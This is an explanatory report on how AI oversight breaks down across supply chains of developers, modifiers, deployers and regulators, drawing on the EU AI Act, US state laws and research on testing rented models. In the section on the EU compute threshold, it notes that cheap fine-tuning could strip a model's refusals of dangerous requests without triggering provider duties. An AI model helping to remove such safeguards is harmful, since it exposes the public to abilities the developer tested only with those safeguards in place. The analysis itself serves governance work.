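# Gaps in AI oversight at company and national boundaries, and the arrangements that could close them

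## What does it mean for AI oversight to stop at a boundary?

AI oversight is the work companies and public bodies do to check that an AI system is safe and works as it should, and their power to step in when it does not. It includes testing before release, monitoring during use and investigation after an accident. Most oversight happens inside one organisation or one country, but AI systems pass through several of each. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reported that four AI labs had separately disclosed breaches which their shared testing company regarded as a single issue. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed a report that Washington had dropped its request that American developers keep unreleased models from Britain's AI Security Institute. A boundary gap is a risk that goes unchecked because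 one party's oversight ends before another's begins.

Until recently, it was reasonable to hold one organisation accountable for an AI system. Percy and d’Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, recall that in the early 2020s the risk lay mostly with the team that built an application. That team might rent cloud servers and use standard software libraries, but the algorithms in those libraries were well understood. Since large language models arrived, application builders often start from a model that another company trained and may revise at any time, and whose limits even that company understands only weakly.

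Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe the result as a supply chain of organisations with data flowing between them. In one of their examples, universities buy exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition service. To get a rough idea of the whole network's size, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 organisations that provide large models, ran an automated search of public documents and extracted the relationships described in more than 13,000 of them. They found about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after dropping those that rarely appear. The count is rough because private deals don't appear in public documents and the search was densest around the large model companies.

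### The parties and what they see

The developer, which EU law calls the provider, is the company that trains the model. It chooses the training data, holds the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and decides when to release it. It knows much less about what happens after release. Customers usually reach the model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there were typically few checks, if any, on who these customers were or what they intended.

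An evaluator is a person or body that tests a model. Some evaluators work at the developer, some at other companies and some in government. The government bodies are generally called AI safety institutes, and they include Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An outside evaluator normally sees only what the developer agrees to show it. It can report a problem but usually cannot make anyone fix it.

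The cloud host owns the data centres where the model runs. It can switch a service off, but it has little reason to study what its customers' applications decide, and its contracts may forbid it from looking. The same few hosts, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, can appear at several points in one chain.

A model often passes from its developer to a modifier, a company that changes it before anyone uses it. The most common way to do this is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of specialised examples. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a policy document from the US telecommunications agency, points out that fine-tuning can either reduce or worsen dangers already present in the original. Tests of the original therefore answer only some of a buyer's questions about the modified version.

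The deployer uses the system in its own work or services. It knows who its customers are, what its staff do with the output, and which mistakes would be serious. But it typically has no access to the model's inner workings, and often doesn't even have a description of how the developer trained and tested the model.

The affected outsider has no say in any of these arrangements and sees only what the system does to them. There are also two kinds of public authority. The home authority is in the jurisdiction where the developer is based, and it can usually compel the developer to answer questions. The host authority is in the jurisdiction where people use the model or are harmed by it, and its power is strongest over the deployer.

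A single firm may fill several of these roles. Cen and colleagues observe that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. When one company both develops and deploys a model, a manager can order staff to share information between the two roles, whereas separate companies have to negotiate for it.

### Many hands

When many people contribute to a result, it is hard to say who is to blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) sets out the four levels at which she saw it operate. First, no one person at a company makes all the decisions about its software. Second, separate groups within the company write separate modules, and some modules come from other firms. Third, the finished program depends on other programs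 that may be unreliable. Fourth, the software runs on hardware, so after an accident it can be difficult to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them was at fault. Nissenbaum wrote that the immediate causes of a mishap frequently "do not converge with its locus of decision making".

A standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three of their deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. One operator was so used to cryptic error messages that she ignored them. Many of the people involved could have acted differently, but any one of the failings might not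 have been fatal without the others.

Machine learning involves even more people. One group defines the task, such as sorting loan applications into good and bad risks. Others choose the type of model, train it, compare versions and monitor the chosen one once it is in use. If they start from a pre-trained model, they also inherit the choices of everyone who worked on it. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless consider tracing harm back through such a model a solvable technical problem.

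Cobbe and colleagues give a reason to be less hopeful. In a supply chain, each organisation keeps running its own component and sells access to it as a service, whereas in the older picture a vendor assembled components into a finished product. A vendor can, given time, read its copy of a code library, but it cannot do the same with a model on somebody else's servers, and the model it tested in March may have changed by June. For rented models, this seems to me the stronger argument.

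A model is easier to examine if anyone can download its weights, but the weights alone do not show what went into its training.

### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a party cannot see along its own supply chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but it may not know who is involved beyond that. Its knowledge is incomplete even within the horizon. For example, a deployer can know which company trained its model without knowing what data that company used.

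This matters most for risk assessment, on which much AI policy relies. Judging the risk of a system in use requires knowing both how the developer built it and what the deployer does with it. But the developer cannot foresee the many ways its customers will use the system, and the deployer cannot inspect how it was built. In many cases, no party can reliably assess the overall risk, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk management is arguably the wrong approach for such chains of developers and deployers.

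That conclusion goes further than the argument for it. The argument shows that no party can do the whole assessment alone, but it leaves open whether the parties could share the missing knowledge. NTIA wants developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers to report back on changes and actual effects. Cobbe and colleagues consider similar measures, such as requiring AI services to find out who their customers are and what they want the model for, as banks must, but they caution that such checks extend what a party can see by only a step or two.

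### Four things an overseer needs

Seeing a risk is only part of overseeing it. A journalist may discover exactly what is wrong with a system and have no power to change it. For any given risk, a party that is to do the whole job needs four things:

- Access: it can examine or test the system itself, in the form in which people use it.
- Information: it knows enough about how the system came about and what happens in use to recognise the risk.
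- Authority: it can correct the problem or compel someone else to, under a contract or under the law.
- Duty: it has an obligation to look for the risk and act on it, and somebody can hold it to that obligation.

A boundary gap exists where no single party has all four for a given risk. This test is this report's own way of sorting cases and has no legal standing.

Access and information are easy to confuse. A deployer can send a rented model a million test questions without learning anything about its training data, and a regulator can hold extensive documents on a model that its staff have never run. The test also overlaps with older conditions for moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts require that a person had some control over the outcome, could have known the consequences and was free to act otherwise. Those conditions mostly help to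 decide whether blame is fair. The list above includes duty because oversight has to happen before anyone knows there is something to blame someone for, and a party with the means to check may have no reason to.

Because of the single-party requirement, the test counts a gap even where two companies cover a risk between them through informal cooperation. This may seem too strict, but such cooperation can end with a change of management or a commercial quarrel, so it seems right to count these cases and then ask how firm the cooperation is. There is no gap when a party has all four but does the work badly. That is ordinary negligence, which calls for different remedies.

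### An invented example: the bank in country C

Suppose a developer in country A trains a general-purpose language model, and an outside evaluator, also in A, tests it before release. A vendor in country B fine-tunes the model to assess loan applications, using records from lenders in B. A bank in country C rents the fine-tuned model, which runs on a cloud provider's servers.

In B, people without a steady monthly salary often default, so the fine-tuned model learns to associate irregular income with default. In C, many reliable borrowers work in farming or tourism and earn most of their money in a few months. The bank tests the model on 10,000 past loans that borrowers repaid. Seasonal workers took out 500 of these loans, and the model would have refused 300 of those 500. The bank does not record who works seasonally, so it attributes these refusals, 3 per cent of the sample, to the normal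 error of such tools.

Once the system is in use, the mistake becomes harder to find. The bank sees which of its borrowers fail to repay, but it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The refused applicants know only that they did not get a loan.

The table shows who has what for this one risk, the wrongful refusal of loans to seasonal workers. It assumes that C's law requires banks to lend fairly and that the vendor's contract contains no promise about fair lending.

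| Party | Access | Information | Authority | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (A) | Original model only | Original training, nothing about the loans | Can withdraw the original model | No |
| Evaluator (A) | Original model, before release | Its own test results | No | Only to its client |
| Cloud host | Servers, not their content | No | Can cut off the service | No |
| Vendor (B) | Yes | Fine-tuning data, nothing about C's applicants | Yes, can retrain | No |
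| Bank (C) | Can test, cannot inspect | Its own decisions, not the fine-tuning data | Can stop using it, cannot retrain | Yes |
| Refused applicant (C) | No | Own refusal only | Can complain | No |
| Authorities in A and B | Through the firm at home | What that firm holds | Over that firm | Not for borrowers in C |
| Authority in C | Through the bank | What the bank holds | Over the bank | Yes |

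No row is complete. The bank comes fairly close, since it has the duty and could end the harm tomorrow by switching the system off. It doesn't do so because it doesn't know the harm exists. The vendor could repair the model and has the fine-tuning data that would explain the fault, but it doesn't know about C's seasonal workers and has no duty to them.

NTIA concluded that both the developers and the deployers of algorithms should be accountable. In a comment to NTIA, the Center for Data Innovation wanted regulators to concentrate on deployers because they make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect people. Other commenters favoured concentrating on developers, who have knowledge nobody else has. The bank example supports NTIA's conclusion, since giving the bank a heavier duty to answer for its lending would not by itself make the fine-tuning data available. Writing about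 the European Commission's draft AI Act, Cobbe and colleagues also warned that a party that cannot give an assurance may be tempted to pretend that it can.

The gap would not exist if the bank had fine-tuned the model itself, on its own records. The bank would have known both the data and the applicants, and it could have tested and retrained the model, so wrongful refusals would have been its own failure.

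### Where the boundaries lie

Information is usually the first thing lost between developer and deployer, and it is lost in both directions. A modifier between them makes this worse, because the deployer may have no dealings with the original developer. In the example, the bank's contract is with the vendor, and the developer may never have heard of the bank.

The boundary between developer and evaluator is mainly one of access and authority. The evaluator in A tested what the developer gave it, before the loan model existed. If it had found a fault in the original, the developer would still have decided what to do about it.

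A company and an outsider often have no contract, and so no obvious channel between them. The refused applicant does not know that a vendor exists. It can also be unclear who is owed an explanation. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a company that exposes a whole group to a higher rate of error must account to everyone in the group or only to the individual who suffers the harm. A seasonal worker who got her loan, but ran a greater risk of refusal than her neighbour, would be owed an explanation only if the company must account to the whole group.

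National borders mainly limit authority, but companies can also take advantage of them. Cobbe and colleagues describe firms that send parts of production, such as labelling training data, to countries with weaker labour or privacy law. Some laws, including the EU's data protection law, are meant to apply to companies abroad, but enforcing them across a border remains difficult. A border also tends to coincide with one of the other boundaries and reinforce it. For example, if the authority in C wants to see the vendor's fine-tuning data, it can readily compel only the bank, which does not have the data.

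## Why can a company not fully check a model it buys?

The bank in country C missed the fault in its loan model because it had no record of which borrowers worked seasonally. Better records would have solved that problem, but other problems are outside a buyer's control. A buyer can run two kinds of test. In a component test, it examines one part, such as the model alone. In a whole-system test, it sends cases through the entire process, from the application form to the final decision, and checks the results.

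### Access only through an interface

A company that rents a model sees only its answers, which is a problem when someone asks for reasons. Suppose the law requires an employer to explain why its hiring tool rejected an applicant, and the tool relies on a score from an outside vendor. An analyst using LIME, a common technique, makes many small random changes to the application, records how the result changes each time, and fits a straight-line approximation that gives a weight to each fact about the applicant.

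Explaining one of a model's scores can take hundreds or thousands of queries. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, assume that buyers would rarely send that many to a vendor's model, because the cost could rise by several orders of magnitude. An employer that wanted explanations for 10,000 applicants, at 1,000 queries each, would need ten million queries. It is cheaper to ask the vendor to explain its score and combine that with an explanation of the employer's own model, which uses the vendor's score as an input. If the vendor reports that a year of experience adds 3 points to its score, and each of those points adds 2 to the employer's score, the employer will calculate that a year of experience adds 6. But if a year of experience actually adds only 2 points to the vendor's score, the correct figure is 4.

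Hopkins and colleagues worked out how far such errors can build up along a chain of *d* models, each feeding the next. Let E_d be the expected squared error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream, and E_1 the error in the explanation that reaches the applicant. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that

E_1 ≤ a^(d−1) × E_d + b × (1 + a + … + a^(d−2))

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on how noisy the explanations are and how sharply the models react to their inputs. With a = 2, b = 1 and an upstream error of 1, the limit is 3 for a chain of two models and 15 for a chain of four. If *a* were below 1 the limit would level off, so the result is worrying only for chains in which each link amplifies the errors it receives.

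They also simulated chains of small neural networks on artificial data, in 50 trials with 100 inputs each. As the chains grew longer, and as more models fed into each step, the explanations assembled from suppliers' reports differed more from those made with full access. Rejected applicants who followed an assembled explanation also had to change more about their applications to reverse the decision. The direction of these effects was fairly consistent, but networks this small can't show how large the effects would be in a commercial product. A buyer that could afford all the queries would avoid the problem, so the interface is an obstacle here mainly because queries cost money.

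### Instructions that other parties add

A language model receives more text than its user types. The developer can place standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before the user's message. A vendor that builds a product on the model can add its own, and so can the deployer. Each party usually sees only the instructions it wrote, and the developer's take precedence over the rest. Asking the model to reveal the hidden instructions is unreliable, because they may include an order to keep them confidential. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) cites such an order in a prompt that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service suggested to its customers.

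Their experiment tested whether the layer that contains a piece of information affects a model's output. They used six commercial models from 2024, two each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and a list of 50 demographic groups. They told each model, in either the system prompt or the user's message, that it was talking to a member of one group, and asked it to describe all 50. They repeated this with every other group as the audience. A sentiment classifier scored how negative each description was, and the researchers measured how much the score for a described group varied with the audience.

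The range was wider when the system prompt gave the audience's identity, by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o. Neumann and colleagues write that this held for all six models, but their figure for GPT-4o mini is −0.003, which is essentially no difference. They also had the models rank four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, including one on organ transplants. Five of the six models departed further from their usual ranking when the system prompt gave the user's identity than when the user stated it.

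These models are two years old, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers also wrote the instructions themselves because they could not see the developers' own. Still, they showed that a line of text in a layer the buyer never sees can change a decision. A test of the whole system reflects whatever hidden instructions are in force that day, but the buyer cannot tell whether those instructions caused the result or whether someone has since rewritten them.

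### Updates without notice

A test result holds for the version the buyer tested and may not hold for later ones. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an upstream update can break products further down the supply chain, and that the companies that make those products may be unable to reverse its effects.

Developers can reduce the problem by selling dated versions. Four of the six models that Neumann and colleagues tested had a date in their name, so a customer could for a time keep using the version it had checked. But a vendor between the developer and the customer can still change its own instructions, filters or thresholds.

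Hiring software is the best-documented case. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that when a hiring tool becomes less fair, the employer cannot tell whether the vendor has changed the algorithm or different people are applying. They reviewed three sets of regulations and the research on hiring software, but did not run an experiment.

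An employer can do somewhat better by keeping 1,000 old applications, sending them through the system every week and comparing the answers. The applications never change, so if one group's pass rate among them drops sharply, something in the system must have changed. But the employer would not learn who made the change, and it would notice only changes that affect the kinds of application in its set.

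Past decisions are harder to check. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that vendors may not keep old versions of their models and that employers may not log the settings they used. If a rejected applicant complains six months later, it may be impossible to run the same version of the system with the same settings.

### Unknown training data and earlier design choices

Developers are disclosing less about the models that companies buy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data is among the major gaps.

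Without this information, a buyer can misread its own tests. If its test cases were in the training data, the model may do better on them than on new ones. Hopkins and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a vendor fine-tunes a model on a dataset without knowing that the developer had already used it. The model may then be overconfident about cases like those in the dataset, and the vendor has no reason to look for this.

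Choices made in training can also limit what a buyer can fix. In their other case study, Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. The background of each photograph, land or water, stood in for a sensitive characteristic such as race, which should not affect the answer. They trained base models under fairness rules of different kinds and strengths, then fine-tuned each one under further fairness rules, as a buyer might.

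A stricter rule from the developer left the buyer with a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The developer's choice of rule also affected the outcome more than the buyer's choice did. In a separate proof, Hopkins and colleagues showed that a buyer can undo the developer's rule, but doing so makes something else worse. They used fairness only as an example and expect other design choices to have similar effects.

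The experiment probably makes the constraint look tighter than it has to be, because the researchers fine-tuned only the last layer of each network, which left the simulated buyer little room to adapt the model. A company that retrains more of the model may escape some of the constraint. Most companies that rent a model cannot do this, though, and a buyer that gets disappointing results may not know whether the cause is its own data or a decision the developer made a year earlier.

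### Faults that appear only in combination

Even a company that knew everything about each part of a system could have trouble judging how the parts behave together. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of a hiring system with three parts. The CV parser ignores group membership, the ranking program aims for equal selection rates, and the employer sets a cut-off that satisfies the US four-fifths rule. The whole system can discriminate even though each part meets its own standard of fairness.

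Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate counts as evidence of discrimination if it is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate. The employer then has to show that its procedure is job-related. Suppose 2,500 people from each of two groups, X and Y, apply for jobs. One vendor supplies a CV filter, and another supplies a skills test for those who pass it.

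| | Group X | Group Y | Y's rate ÷ X's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,500 | 2,500 | |
| Pass the CV filter | 1,250 (50% of applicants) | 1,100 (44% of applicants) | 0.88 |
| Pass the skills test | 625 (50% of those who took it) | 484 (44% of those who took it) | 0.88 |
| Whole process | 25% of applicants | 19.4% of applicants | 0.77 |

Each vendor can truthfully report a ratio of 0.88, which is above 0.80. But the ratio for the whole process is 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77, which fails. Group Y has 484 successful applicants and would have needed 500. For the whole process to pass, each stage would need a ratio of at least 0.894 if there were two equally unfair stages, or 0.928 if there were three. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that regulations leave it unclear whether to apply the rule at screening, at interview or at final hiring, and in this example that choice determines whether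 the employer passes.

The multiplication works because the ratio for the skills test comes from people who had already passed the CV filter. If the test's vendor had calculated 0.88 from unfiltered applicants, the two figures would not be enough to work out the combined ratio. If both stages favoured exactly the same people, everyone who passed the filter would also pass the test, and the combined ratio would stay at 0.88. If the stages agreed completely about group X but only as often as chance about group Y, it would be 0.39. To report the right figure, the test's vendor therefore needs to know who passed the other vendor's filter.

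In this example two moderate disadvantages add up, but components can also change what other components do. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a workplace support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, another model writes a crisis response, and a moment of stress leads to a formal report. Someone who tested each part separately might find that they all worked as intended. The case is invented and the paper contains no measurements, so it shows how such failures could happen but not how common they are.

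### Can the deployer just test the whole system?

Despite these difficulties, the deployer can test the complete system on its own data without examining how the parts work. This is enough in the hiring example. If the employer records which group each applicant belongs to, it can count 625 successful applicants from one group and 484 from the other, and so find a problem that neither vendor could have found alone. The same count would also reveal unfairness that came from a hidden instruction or from the training data.

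Testing is less good at finding rare faults. If a system fails once in 1,000 cases, a test of 1,000 representative cases has a 37 per cent chance of containing no failures. It takes about 3,000 cases to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. The deployer's own data may also lack examples of situations that will matter next year. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, are harder still to test. As Neumann and Singh note, an agent can select its tools as it works, so the chain of components may differ from one task to the next.

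The deployer may also learn that something went wrong without learning why. Neumann and Singh accept that tests of a finished application can detect some of these combined effects, but argue that the tester often cannot identify the cause, or even recognise that several components produced the result together. Even when anyone can download the model's weights, the filters and instructions that other companies have put around it may stay hidden.

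Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and claim that even if all the parties cooperated fully, none would see enough to audit the combined system. This seems too strong. With both vendors' cooperation, an auditor could run each hiring stage alone and then run the two together, which is close to what Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend. The employer could do part of this without help by sending all 5,000 applicants straight to the skills test, unless a single vendor sold both stages as one product.

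Finding the cause does not settle who should fix the problem. In the hiring example, both vendors have passed their own tests, and raising either one's ratio from 0.88 to 0.91 would be enough, so each can reasonably suggest that the other do it. The employer can change its cut-offs or find another supplier, but it cannot retrain either model.

### What sellers disclose about their own tests

Little public information exists about how sellers test AI agents, so a buyer may be unable to use the seller's tests to fill gaps in its own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected what was publicly available on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. It found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. It documented third-party tests for only three.

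Someone may still have run the tests. Staufer and colleagues relied on published material and did no testing themselves, and a vendor may show results to a large customer in confidence. But the researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

Even when a seller publishes results, they often don't cover the whole product. Only four of the agents had a safety report, or system card, about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Others relied on reports about the underlying model. Such reports test only one part of an agent, which also has tools, a memory and rules about when to ask for permission. Staufer and colleagues stress that these other parts shape an agent's behaviour as much as the model's abilities do.

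HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses build agents by filling in templates, and it runs only on OpenAI's models. HubSpot reports that a security firm tried to break into the system but does not publish the method or the findings. Neither HubSpot nor the business that sets up the agent can see everything the other contributes.

A buyer that distrusts one product may try a competitor's, but the competitor may use the same model. Apart from the products of Chinese companies and the leading model developers, most of the 30 agents rely mainly on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Only nine explicitly let customers choose between providers. Cen and colleagues found similar concentration in their map of the AI supply chain. Among 3,677 companies with established ties to one another, the most connected tenth held about 80 per cent of the ties. Among the 1,204 companies with model-related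 ties, the figure was about 85 per cent.

These percentages are based on documented relationships, not sales, and the map is densest around the large model companies. Cen and colleagues think a measure based on revenue would probably show more concentration. The map also shows how a buyer can end up with a model from a company it never dealt with. For instance, IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one.

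Products built on the same model share its faults as well as its costs. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer warned that a decline in one model's safety could affect hundreds of agents. But Staufer and colleagues also observe that evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models because so many products depend on them. One thorough test of an OpenAI model would be useful to every Breeze customer, although each would still have to test the agent it built.

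## How does the law divide duties between developers, modifiers and deployers?

A company that cannot find out how a supplier trained and tested a model may have a legal right to some of that information. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the fullest set of rules, with separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models, companies that build systems on them and organisations that use those systems. In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus changed some of these duties and postponed others.

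The Act uses "provider" for both the company behind a model and the company behind a finished system, so one product can have two providers. In the bank example, the developer in country A is the model's provider, the vendor in country B is the loan system's provider, and the bank in country C is the deployer.

### Four articles of the AI Act

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested the model and to give information to companies that build on it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that this information is generic. A developer has to document known biases in its training data, but it need not predict how the risks would differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London, and it probably couldn't. The information also goes to the vendor that adapts the model, so a bank that uses the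 adapted model would have to ask the vendor for it.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, guard against misuse and report serious incidents.

The other two articles concern high-risk systems, which include systems for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under Article 25, a different company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on such a system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that turned a writing assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants would become a provider.

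The original provider then has to help the new one. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this includes supplying adequate documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. Buyers often lack this information and access. But the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use may be enough to avoid the duty.

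Article 25 also covers suppliers, such as a developer whose model goes into a vendor's high-risk system. The two companies must agree in writing on what information, access and help the vendor will get. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. A vendor that downloads an open general-purpose model would therefore need an agreement with a developer that may not know the vendor exists.

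Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check the quality of the data they put in, monitor the system and keep its logs. They must also stop using the system if they have reason to think it poses a risk. Reed and colleagues regard most of these as duties to take care, and only the duty to stop as absolute.

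| Article | Who has the duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| 25 | Original and new providers of high-risk systems, and their suppliers | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Same as Article 25 |

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the Omnibus moved most of these duties to the later dates and took effect six days before the first original deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities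 as reasons. For at least 28 months, therefore, model developers have duties under the Act while most companies that build or use high-risk systems do not. A vendor that wants technical access from a developer cannot yet rely on Article 25 to get it.

If country C were in the EU and all four articles applied, the vendor would be the provider of a high-risk system, and Article 10 would require it to use data suited to the place where its customers operate. It would have to check whether loan records from B were a good guide to borrowers in C, and might then learn about the seasonal workers. The vendor could already test and retrain the model, so the Act would add the missing duty and a reason to find the missing information. The gap would close if the vendor did this properly, but only because credit assessment is on the high-risk list.

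The Omnibus also lets deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain kinds of bias. Subject to safeguards, an employer could use such data to compare how a hiring tool treats different groups, but the amendment expressly does not require this.

Supervision is also divided between the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the Omnibus gives it sole charge of many systems that a developer builds on its own model. If another company builds the system, a national authority normally supervises that company while the AI Office supervises the developer. Even when the AI Office has sole charge of a system, a national authority still supervises any deployer with no corporate link to the provider. As a result, when a fault arises between two companies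 with different supervisors, neither supervisor may deal with it.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model may have to take on the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, those duties apply if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' numerical indicator is compute, the number of operations used in training. They presume a significant change if the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

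For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Developers often do not publish how much compute they used for training, so the guidelines include a fallback. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* says that a modifier that cannot find or estimate the original figure should use one third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 for any other model. A company that used 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the model in this example would be below the threshold if it knew the original figure, but above the fallback threshold if it could not find or estimate that figure. The fallback is stricter for every model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

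According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a modifier above the threshold must provide documentation, a summary of training data and a copyright policy only for the training it added. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modifier must meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission. The original developer may still have to comply as well.

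The threshold applies only to modifiers other than the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that later training by the original developer, including fine-tuning, counts as part of the same model's life. The developer's duties therefore still cover the model after it makes a small change, while a vendor that makes the same change usually has no such duties.

### How much can a company change below the line?

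A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a word fragment) of training text. If a developer trained a model with 200 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens, the training took about 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 2.5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations. To reach the threshold, a modifier would have to train the whole model on about 8.3 trillion more tokens, a third of what the developer used.

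The table compares some smaller changes. It assumes 1,000 tokens for each loan file and 500 for each example of an answer.

| Change to the model or system | Added training compute | Share of the 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 loan files | 1.2 × 10^20 | About 1/83,000 |
| Adding a web browser and a payment tool | None | 0 |
| Switching off a filter that checks the answers | None | 0 |
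| Training the model on 10,000 examples to stop refusing dangerous requests | 6 × 10^18 | About 1/1,700,000 |

Whether 10,000 examples would remove a model's refusals depends on the model and the method. But a modifier could use 10 million examples and still reach less than a thousandth of the threshold. Only a company with resources close to a major developer's is likely to cross it.

CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the core question as whether there is a significant change, and the one-third compute figure as an indicative rule of thumb. Removing safeguards could well count as a significant change in systemic risk. Adding tools is harder to classify, since it can make a system much more capable without altering the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed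 one third of the original compute. A company that relied on this answer could remove a model's safeguards with less compute than that and conclude that it had no duties as a model provider. The developer would have tested the model with its safeguards, and nobody would have a clear duty to test it without them.

A high threshold makes sense for most fine-tuning, which makes a model better at one task. A rule that made every small vendor a model provider would produce a lot of paperwork about minor changes, and a vendor whose task is high-risk will have duties as the provider of the system anyway. This reasoning is much weaker for removed safeguards, because the danger comes from abilities that the model already had. The threshold counts training operations, so it can miss a small amount of training that does a lot of harm.

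From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans the sale in the EU of AI systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. A company that removed the safeguards from an image generator and sold the result could break this rule even if it did no training. Similar rules could cover other dangerous uses, but legislators would have to identify each use in advance.

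### Which parties do US state laws cover?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, regulate developers of frontier models. According to Mondaq, New York adopted California's definition of a large developer, which requires annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish their safety protocols for catastrophic risks and report safety incidents, and the laws also cover models that a company uses only internally. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so the wrongful refusal of a few hundred loans would fall far below the threshold.

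Colorado started from the other end of the chain. Its 2024 AI Act would have imposed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that drops this duty and focuses on informing people. The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warns that a pending challenge from the AI company xAI could delay it.

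The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public services. A deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, it must describe the tool's part in the decision and explain how to find out the tool's name, version and developer. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review, which the deployer must offer where commercially reasonable. The refused applicant in the bank example did not know that a vendor existed, but a refused borrower in Colorado could generally find out.

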